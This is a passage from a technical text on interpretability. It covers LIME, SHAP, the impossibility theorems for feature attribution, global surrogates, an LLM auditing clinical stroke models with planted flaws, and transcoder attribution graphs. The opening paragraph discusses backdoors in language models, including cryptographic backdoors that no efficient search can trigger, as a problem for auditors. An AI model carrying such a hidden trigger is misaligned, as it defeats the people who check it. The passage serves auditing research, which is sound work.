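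Queries are much less likely to be enough for large language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers of just three tokens, and a tester who doesn't know what to look for can try only a tiny fraction of them. Kabra and colleagues also cite 2024 work that used cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient search can trigger. The weights must contain whatever produces such behaviour, so access to them could be much more useful than it was for the simulated patients. But so far, language models have found only indirect traces of backdoors in weights, and the most detailed readings come from networks thousands of times smaller than the models auditors most need to check.

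## Explaining one prediction with a local linear model

When a network rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know which parts of the application counted against them and what would happen if those parts changed. A local linear model can provide this information without explaining what every weight does. It has one coefficient for each input feature, which estimates how changing that feature would affect the network's output. The estimates apply only near that input, and a researcher can often fit the model just by querying the network.

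### Slopes in a network of ReLU units

In a network of ReLU units, the local linear model can be exact. For a given input, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active hidden unit (one with a positive total) and a 0 for every inactive one. A network with one hidden layer then computes

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, D stays the same and f is a linear function of x. Its slopes are the entries of W₂DW₁, the gradient of the output with respect to x.

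At (0.4, 0.4), the totals in the example network are 0.8 for h1 and −0.2 for h2, so only h1 is active. The slopes are (1, 1), and the local model is x1 + x2. At (0.6, 0.6), both units are active, the slopes are (−1, −1), and the local model is 2 − x1 − x2. The network outputs 0.8 for both inputs, but raising x1 slightly increases the output in the first case and decreases it in the second. Each model is exact only within its own region. If x1 rises by more than 0.2 from (0.4, 0.4), h2 becomes active and the first model is no longer correct.

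Computing a gradient normally requires access to the weights, but someone with only query access can estimate it by changing one input at a time. For an image network, researchers often display the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels the output is most sensitive to.

### Linear maps for a single prompt

Language models do not consist of straight pieces. They use smooth non-linearities, rescale their vectors and compute attention weights that depend on the whole text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless found a way to write a model's output for one prompt as a linear function of its token vectors:

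y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix computed for this prompt. The method runs the model once and then freezes some of the values the model computed. For example, one common non-linearity is Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x). For x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, and freezing it leaves the linear function 0.731 · x. Golden also freezes the attention weights and the rescaling. In tests on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the linear map reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand at lower numerical precision.

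Each matrix depended on only a few directions. For the unfinished sentence "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions to possible next words such as "most".

These matrices do not predict the output for a different prompt, because they are not slopes. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, Swish(x) rises by 0.094. The true slope at x = 1 predicts a rise of 0.093, but the frozen function predicts only 0.073 because it holds the sigmoid fixed. Golden notes that the near-exact match holds at the original input but not at nearby ones. The method therefore divides one output among the tokens, which is weaker than modelling the network's local behaviour.

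Other recent work uses true slopes but looks for a map that holds for many inputs. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) starts from the slopes of a vision-language model around one image and notes that the model's non-linearity makes such estimates noisy. The Jacobian lens, which *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies to a new type of model, averages the slopes over a large collection of texts. Averaging can hide how a model behaves on individual inputs. In the example network, the slopes at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) average to zero.

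### Fitting a model to random changes

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known method for query access in 2016. They called it LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It has five steps:

1. Describe the input by d simplified features that are either present (1) or absent (0). In a text these can be the words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Create many altered copies by removing features at random. In an image, a fixed reference such as black or the patch's average colour replaces each removed patch.
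3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using the weights.

If z′ is the list of ones and zeros for a copy and z is the copy itself, the last step chooses the coefficients v and the constant v₀ that minimise

Σ π(z′) · (f(z) − v₀ − v·z′)² + λ‖v‖²

where the sum runs over all copies. A common choice for the weight is π(z′) = exp(−m/σ²), where m is the number of removed features and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty λ‖v‖² favours small coefficients. Many versions also limit the number of non-zero coefficients, so that a person can read the result.

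Suppose we want to explain the example network's output of 0 for the input (1, 1), and we replace a removed input by 0. The possible copies are then the four rows of the XOR table. The network treats both inputs alike, so they get the same coefficient. Without a penalty, and with each copy included once, the result depends on the width as follows:

| Width σ | Weight with one input removed | Weight with both removed | Coefficient of each input | R² |
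|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.46 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

R² measures how well the linear model fits the weighted copies. With a narrow neighbourhood, the coefficient approaches −1, which is correct for removing one input, since that raises the output from 0 to 1. With a wide neighbourhood, it approaches zero, because the fit becomes a linear model of all four cases, and no linear model can represent XOR. Both coefficients are calculated correctly, but they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, so an explanation that doesn't state its width is incomplete.

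### What theory predicts for simple models

For tables of numbers, LIME usually divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of training examples. The simplified feature is 1 if a copy's value falls in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated what LIME converges to in this setting as the number of copies grows. They assumed that the copies follow a normal distribution, that there is no penalty, and that the model under study is itself linear, f(x) = a·x + b, so LIME should have no difficulty with it.

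They proved that the coefficient of feature j is proportional to aⱼ, its true slope. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Their formula amounts to

βⱼ = aⱼ · (average of xⱼ inside the bin − average of xⱼ outside the bin)

where both averages use LIME's weights. The factor in brackets differs between features, so the sizes of the coefficients are hard to compare. For f(x) = 10·x1 − 10·x2, the two features matter equally, but in one experiment LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1.

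The factor can also be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width in this experiment from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although the model relied on it as much as before. This happens when the weighted average inside the bin equals the one outside. For example, if a feature follows the standard normal distribution, one of its bins runs from 0 to 0.674. For an input value of 0.5, the coefficient is zero at a width of about 0.69, which a user would have no reason to suspect is special.

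The linear model's prediction for the original input generally differs from the network's output, and the difference does not shrink to zero as the number of copies grows. The same thing happens in the XOR example, even though it has no bins. At a width of 1, the fitted model predicts 0.14 for (1, 1) instead of 0.

These proofs cover a simplified version of LIME. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the same researchers analysed the default program, with its actual weights and arbitrary bins, and again found that coefficients can cancel at certain widths. They also showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, so it can change completely when a value crosses a boundary. For models made of decision trees, the bins produced misleading artefacts.

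### When the neighbourhood is too small

Shrinking LIME's neighbourhood can make its linear model less accurate, even though a smooth function is almost straight over a small enough region. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) applied LIME to a wine classifier. At a neighbourhood width of 0.1, all coefficients were zero because almost all the weight lay on the unaltered input, and a regression on a single point can learn only a constant.

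The penalty makes this worse. In the XOR example, a penalty of λ = 1 shrinks the coefficient at a width of 0.5 from −0.96 to −0.02. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced much of LIME's instability to this effect. The default width for images is 0.25, so even a copy with one patch removed has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with 10 of 20 patches removed has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty then dominates the fit, so the coefficients are close to zero and their order depends on which copies the program happened to draw.

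Widening the neighbourhood avoids the tiny weights but makes the explanation less local. LIME's copies are already far from the original. For photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, Tan and colleagues found a typical distance of about 0.7 times the length of the original image's pixel vector. Both papers therefore change how the copies are drawn.

S-LIME removes features partially instead of completely. For images, it draws each z′ between 1 − σ and 1 and mixes the patch with the reference in that proportion. All copies count equally in the fit. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the true slopes along these mixtures. Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods on eight combinations of a neural network and a dataset, using the best width for each method. LIME's average R² ranged from 0.10 to 0.72 and S-LIME's from 0.56 to 0.97. S-LIME scored clearly higher in seven cases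 and about the same in the eighth. Part of the gain may come from an easier task, because each method has to fit only its own neighbourhood.

S-LIME did better than LIME on a logistic regression model of criminal reoffending, whose important features can be read from its coefficients. LIME found 52% of those features on average, and S-LIME found all of them. But S-LIME cannot handle text, since a word cannot be half removed, and it gives only zeros for decision trees at small widths, because their output is constant within each region. The best width can also vary greatly between inputs, and was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three inputs to the same deep network.

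GLIME builds the weights into the sampling. One version keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all copies equally, which leads to the same limit as LIME. Another adds random noise to the features and needs no reference. Tan and colleagues tested LIME and both GLIME versions on ResNet18, an image classifier, by comparing the 20 highest-ranked patches from runs with different random seeds. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in at least one. LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs shared only 11 or 12 of their 20 patches. Both GLIME versions gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

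However, an explanation can be perfectly stable and contain no information. This could happen with the first version at a width of 0.25, because its formula removes a given patch only about once in nine million draws, so nearly every copy would be the original image. The version with added noise doesn't have this problem, so its result is more convincing.

### Sharing out a prediction with Shapley values

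SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, answers a different question. It divides the difference between the network's output and a baseline output among the features. The rule for doing so comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among the players. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S keep their values and the baseline replaces the others. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

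φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the same as adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when feature i joins.

For the input (0.8, 0.6) and a baseline of (0, 0), the example network outputs 0 at the baseline, 0.8 with only x1 present, 0.6 with only x2 present, and 0.6 with both. Adding x1 first raises the output by 0.8, while adding it after x2 leaves the output at 0.6. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of these two changes, 0.4. Adding x2 changes the output by 0.6 if it comes first and by −0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.6, the difference between the output for this input and the baseline output.

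With 30 features there are more than a billion sets S, so programs usually estimate the values. Kernel SHAP does this with the same kind of regression as LIME, but it has no penalty and uses different weights:

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where k is the number of features present and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For four features, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for k = 1, 2 and 3. When k is 0 or d the formula divides by zero, which in practice means that the linear model must match these two outputs exactly.

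In the example, the constant must be 0 and the coefficients must add up to 0.6. The two remaining copies both have weight ½, so the regression minimises

½(0.8 − v1)² + ½(0.6 − v2)², with v1 + v2 = 0.6

The two outputs add up to 1.4, which is 0.8 too much. The best fit subtracts 0.4 from each and gives v1 = 0.4 and v2 = 0.2, which are the Shapley values.

LIME gives the most weight to perturbed copies that resemble the input. Kernel SHAP gives copies with only one feature present as much weight as copies with only one feature missing, so its result also depends on how the network behaves near the baseline, even when the baseline is far from the input.

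### Choosing what a missing feature becomes

Changing the baseline can change the sign of an input's Shapley value. At (0.6, 0.6), each input of the example network has a Shapley value of 0.4 if the baseline is (0, 0), and −0.1 if it is (0.5, 0.5). The signs differ because the network outputs 0.8 at (0.6, 0.6), which is more than its output of 0 at the first baseline but less than its output of 1 at the second. In images, a black baseline hides the role of black pixels, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

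SHAP programs for tables often average over rows of real data instead of using a single baseline. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), earlier work found that explanations became more stable but took more computation as the number of rows rose from 100 to 1,000.

Replacing features separately also creates unnatural inputs. A copy may combine one person's age with another's occupation, or contain half a photograph on a grey background. The network may never have seen anything similar in training, so the explanation can reflect how the network handles strange inputs.

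Different methods give different coefficients even with the same baseline. The table shows the coefficients of both inputs in the example network with a baseline of (0, 0). The network outputs 0.8 at each of the two points.

| Method | At (0.4, 0.4) | At (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 |
| S-LIME for images, very narrow | 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.6 and −0.6 |
| LIME, very narrow, no penalty | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
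| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

All of these numbers are correct. At (0.6, 0.6), raising x1 a little lowers the output, so the gradient is negative. Removing x1 also lowers the output, from 0.8 to 0.6, so LIME's coefficient is 0.2. S-LIME's coefficient is the slope multiplied by the distance to the baseline, and the Shapley values divide the total of 0.8 among the inputs. Someone who took a positive Shapley value to mean that raising x1 would raise the output would be wrong at the second point.

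### Measuring local fit and agreement between runs

A user can check how well a local linear model fits by calculating its R² on the weighted copies:

R² = 1 − Σπ(f − g)² / Σπ(f − f̄)²

Here g is the linear model's prediction and f̄ is the weighted average output. Ideally, the user calculates R² on new copies that were not used in the fit. Gaudel and colleagues found that R² peaked at about the same width at which the explanations best identified the features a model really used, so R² can help the user choose the width.

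In practice the fit is often mediocre. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used LIME to explain a model's predictions of whether each of 120 people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME's median R² was 0.545 with 5,000 copies per explanation. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so the figure may differ for neural networks, though it is in the middle of the range that Gaudel and colleagues found for them.

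The same kind of score means little for SHAP. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) reports nearly perfect fidelity for explanations of neural networks that detect faults in power systems and predict energy use. For SHAP, it measures whether the coefficients add up to the network's output. Kernel SHAP forces the sum to match, so the score would be just as good if the method divided the output wrongly among the inputs. Patel found that the error in the sum was practically zero in all 3,240 explanations.

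To measure agreement, a user repeats the explanation R times with different random seeds and compares the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

consistency = 2/(R(R − 1)) · Σ ρ(run a, run b)

In Patel's study, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Each explanation covered only 12 features and used thousands of queries, which is a much easier task than ranking dozens of image patches. The figures also may not carry over to other models. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) compared a neural network with a tree-based model and found that LIME's stability depended strongly on the model being explained, while SHAP was more consistent. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that repeated runs can produce different explanations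 even for confident predictions.

Another simple check is to change the number of copies. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, explained the decisions of three neural text classifiers with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies, and compared the results with those from LIME's default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84% and 82% on two collections of texts but only 71.5% on a third, made up of film reviews. Longer texts need more copies because they have more words to remove. The differences levelled off as the number of copies grew, so a user can keep adding copies until the explanation stops changing.

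Repeated runs also help distinguish the effects of other changes from random variation. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a broad age range and left the model unchanged. With three equally wide ranges, the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, but the typical change in Kernel SHAP's coefficient for age was 59 times as large as the change between two runs on the original data. For LIME, it was about three times as large. With most of the finer ranges, LIME's change was smaller than the difference between runs, so without the repeated runs a reader could have mistaken random variation for an effect of the age ranges.

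LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, so checking it would not have revealed that the coefficients had changed. The three most important features also stayed the same for most people. The list of top features was therefore more reliable in this study than the exact coefficients.

### An impossibility result

Good fit and good agreement still don't guarantee that an explanation answers the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing at questions such as "Would the output rise if this feature increased?" The theorem covers every method with two properties:

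- **Completeness:** the coefficients add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output.
- **Linearity:** if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's coefficient depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. The gradient itself is not complete, and neither is LIME in general, so the theorem does not apply to them.

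The proof also makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, which is nearly always true. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a different piecewise linear function outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

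The idea is that a complete method has to account for the whole route from the baseline to the input, so changes far from the input affect the coefficients. Compare three functions at (0.6, 0.6) with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Function | Slopes at (0.6, 0.6) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| The example network | −1 and −1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| ⅔·x1 + ⅔·x2 | ⅔ and ⅔ | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| 2 − x1 − x2 | −1 and −1 | −0.6 and −0.6 |

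The first two functions have the same Shapley values, but raising x1 has opposite effects on them. The first and third are identical near the input, but their Shapley values have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every input, every feature and every pair of local behaviours that someone might want to tell apart. For any rule that uses only the coefficient to decide whether a network has a certain behaviour, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. Sensitivity here is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting its absence.

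A coefficient of zero can also be misleading. At (1, 1), both inputs of the example network have a Shapley value of 0, yet removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the values alone.

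The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods could work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could answer two questions. The first was whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and the second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. On the five tabular datasets, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, where each feature was a single pixel, no method did much better than guessing.

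*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related proof that coefficients for individual features cannot represent very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving coefficients to groups of features instead. People can also deliberately make local linear explanations misleading, so an auditor should be wary of explanations that a model's owner provides.

### Questions that remain answerable

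Despite the impossibility result, the gradient, where it exists, still correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour. Shapley values also remain a valid way to divide a total. The theorem only rules out using them, without further assumptions, to infer what the network would do if a feature changed.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly. Suppose an output can change by at most L times the change in a feature, and a user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Running the network at n random points in that range never gives a false alarm, and detects the effect with a probability of at least

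1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to detect the effect of a single feature with 92% probability. Testing ten features that may act together takes about 20,000 queries to reach a probability above 90%, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. The method is therefore impractical for all the pixels of an image, but practical for a loan application with a few values that the applicant could change.

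Answering a precise question may only require running the network once. To find out how the example network's output at (0.6, 0.6) changes when x1 rises to 0.8, someone can run it on (0.8, 0.6). The output falls from 0.8 to 0.6, although x1 had a positive Shapley value.

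## Approximating a whole network with a simpler model

A local explanation covers one input and its neighbourhood, but a hospital considering a network that predicts which patients will die needs to know how it makes predictions for all kinds of patients. The hospital can fit a global surrogate, a single simpler model that approximates the network's outputs over the whole range of inputs. Large language models are too complicated for this, so researchers replace some of their parts with ones that are easier to interpret and leave the rest in place.

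### Fitting a global surrogate

The procedure requires only query access:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as real records or random points that cover a range.
2. Run the network on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a simpler model to these outputs.
4. On new inputs, calculate R² in the same way as for a local linear model, but let every input count equally.
5. Find the inputs where the surrogate and the network differ most, and use them to improve the surrogate or to state where it fails.

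The simpler model is fitted to the network's outputs, not the true labels, and its R² is measured against those same outputs. If a network wrongly predicts a lower risk of death for older patients, a simpler model fitted to the actual deaths would show the risk rising with age and hide the network's error.

Suppose the inputs of the example network are spread evenly over the unit square. The output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 on the line x1 + x2 = 1, then falls back to 0 at (1, 1). For every point where raising either input increases the output, there is a mirror-image point where raising it lowers the output by the same amount. The best linear fit is therefore a constant, the average output of 2/3, and its R² is 0. Someone who looked only at its coefficients would conclude that neither input matters, even though the two inputs together completely determine the output.

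The errors show what the linear model lacks. Plotted against x1 + x2, they form a tent that rises from −2/3 to 1/3 and falls back to −2/3, with its peak where the sum is 1. A hinge term, max(0, z − k), can represent this kind of bend, because it stays at zero until z reaches k and then rises in a straight line. Adding one hinge term makes the surrogate exact:

surrogate = x1 + x2 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

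R² also depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. If both inputs stay below ½, the linear model x1 + x2 is exact. The formula x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 reproduces the network's output on all four binary inputs, so its R² there is 1. Over the whole square its R² is 0.2, and at (0.5, 0.5) it gives 0.5 where the network gives 1.

### Between a linear model and the network

A linear model has one slope per input. An additive model replaces each slope with a curve:

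g(x) = c + g₁(x1) + g₂(x2) + … + g_d(x_d)

In an additive surrogate, each input has its own curve, which can be plotted separately, and the effect of one input never depends on the others. Hinge terms in a single input are a simple way to build these curves. For example, max(0, age − 70) lets the predicted risk rise faster after age 70. An interaction term depends on two or more inputs jointly, and the simplest is a product such as x1·x2. A model with 25 inputs has 300 possible pairs, so interactions can quickly make a surrogate long.

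The table shows how well each kind of model can fit the example network over the unit square.

| Surrogate | Best possible R² |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| Additive, with any curves | 0.20 |
| Linear, plus the product x1·x2 | 0.72 |
| Additive, plus the product x1·x2 | 0.92 |
| Linear, plus max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 |

The hinge in the last row is also an interaction, because it bends along the sum of two inputs. A surrogate with only single-input hinges and the product could never exceed 0.92, however many hinges it had. The hidden units of any network bend along weighted sums of their inputs, so a surrogate without hinges on such sums may need many terms to describe a network well.

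### A blinded audit of stroke models

A surrogate of a real clinical model is harder to judge because nobody knows in advance what the model has learned. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, addressed this by planting flaws in models trained on data from real patients. They used the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical variables for 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained the models on the 11,749 patients who entered the trial up to March 1995 and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing.

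They trained four kinds of model to predict death within six months, and the same four to predict death or dependency at six months. Two kinds were fairly readable: logistic regression, and an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model with up to ten pairwise interactions. The others were neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. Each of the eight models also got three flawed copies, which made 32 models in all. The flaws were

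- a subgroup of patients for whom the copy predicted too low a risk
- a known risk factor whose effect the copy reversed
- a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before entering the trial.

Liu and Yang added the flaws to the model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The subgroup flaw lowered the log-odds by 1, which reduces a risk of 50% to 27%.

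GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could write short Python programs, but its tool returned only the audited model's predictions. Liu and Yang asked it for a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The prompt included the three kinds of problem but not the fact that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run and used a program to apply them.

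Astra's surrogates consisted of linear terms, single-input hinges and products of two inputs. On the later patients, they reached a mean R² of 0.976 against the models' log-odds. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted a standard additive surrogate with two interactions, which reached 0.959.

| Kind of model | R² of Astra's surrogates | R² of the standard surrogate | Problems Astra reported per run |
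|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |

The neural networks were the hardest to describe, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be. Astra's surrogates differed from the networks' log-odds by 0.27 on average, or about 7 percentage points for a patient with a risk near 50%. Access to the weights hardly helped. For the two unflawed networks, it raised the mean R² from 0.947 to 0.951. This agrees with Liu and Yang's earlier study of simulated networks whose content they knew.

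Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about three times the 42 in the standard surrogate. The extra terms reduced the unexplained variance from 4.1% to 2.4%. A clinician can't take in 128 terms at a glance, and Liu and Yang describe such a surrogate as something to test rather than to read. The shorter surrogate may be good enough for an overview, but an auditor looking for faults may need the longer one, since a serious flaw can have little effect on R². For example, if a model's log-odds have a variance of 2 and a flaw lowers them by 1 for 6% of patients, a surrogate that misses the flaw but is otherwise perfect would still have an R² of about 0.97.

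### Finding flaws and raising false alarms

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 models, and Astra found the flaw in 23 of them (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, in a logistic regression. A simple audit program found all 24, but its designers knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

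Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. They had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. Most of the failures described a real effect that was smaller than this. Nearly all of these were tiny steps in the tree-based models and boosting machines, whose predictions consist of steps by design. Other failed reports were true only for some patients. The program could not find the remaining 164 problems (15% of the 1,089) in the models at all.

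Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on unflawed models, so its list was a poor guide to whether a model had a planted flaw. The list's order was more useful, since Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. Anyone who can query the model can also check each reported problem, and Liu and Yang suggest having a program do this before a person reads the list. Their results may not apply to subtler flaws or to kinds of flaw not named in the prompt.

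### Describing a model and describing patients

An accurate surrogate can still be wrong about the world, because it reproduces whatever the network has learned, including noise. Astra listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that were not established medical knowledge. Liu and Yang tested each one on the later patients by adding it to a regression on all 25 variables. They counted a relationship as holding if its effect had the predicted direction and was statistically significant.

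Only 68 of the 601 (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. All 17 established relationships also held, so the test could detect real effects. Astra described the models accurately enough that the low figure probably reflects what the models had learned rather than errors in reading them.

A statistical scan of the training patients, done without the models, produced a shorter list of 101 relationships, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that were also significant in the training data, 33% of Astra's held and 30% of the scan's. The scan also found 16 of the 19 distinct relationships from Astra that passed both checks. A researcher who wants to learn about patients would therefore gain little from reading these models instead of studying the data directly.

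### Replacing parts of a language model

No short formula could reproduce a language model's output for every text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead replaced the MLPs, the small feed-forward networks in each block, with a more readable model. They left the attention components in place.

The substitute is a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the vector it was given. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the features a and the predicted MLP output ŷ are

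- aₗ = g(Eₗ·xₗ)
- ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ·aₖ, where k runs from the first layer to layer l

The function g sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to reduce the squared difference between ŷ and the true MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with 88 active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

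Small errors add up when the transcoder replaces every MLP, because each layer receives inputs that are already slightly wrong. With all its MLPs replaced, the small model chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since the researchers had left out those where the original was more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a language model with 0.6 billion weights, but on a narrow set of prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

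Image models show a similar loss. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in an image generator. The generator's new pictures kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

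### Holding the remaining steps fixed for one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They record the original model's attention weights and normalisation factors on that prompt and hold them fixed. They then add a constant to each predicted MLP output so that it matches the true output. The resulting model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains for a similar method.

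The correction guarantees an exact match, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is good. Even the constant surrogate of 2/3 matches the example network at (0.4, 0.4) if we add 0.13 to it.

The benefit of fixing these steps is that effects add up. The influence of an active feature s on a later feature t is

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t. The total input to t, before its threshold, is the sum of these influences. We can do the same in the example network without a transcoder. At (0.6, 0.6), h1 is 1.2 and h2 is 0.2, so h1 contributes 1.2 to the output and h2 contributes −0.4, which gives 0.8. The input to h2 consists of 0.6 from x1, 0.6 from x2 and −1 from the bias.

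For a language model, the features and their influences form a network diagram called an attribution graph. The graph for the prompt "36+59=" in Haiku showed three main routes to the answer 95. One computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while the other two estimated the size of the sum with low and moderate precision. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting the features for "ends in 6" in the real model to the negative of their original values. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit but kept the rough size. The same test on the features for "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the explanation was only partly right.

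Such tests are necessary because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, an attribution graph explains the substitute model, and it explains the original only if the substitute is faithful. They discuss a graph in which a feature for Texas becomes active before a model answers "Austin". When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

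Fixing the attention weights also leaves out why the model attends where it does. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the more interesting step. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question did not show how the model recognised the right answer.

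Making the graphs smaller also makes them less complete. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential parts. For one prompt, a version with 236 features and other nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 means that the graph accounts for all the influences. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

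### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can predict a layer's outputs accurately in a different way from the layer itself. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input from two ReLU units:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

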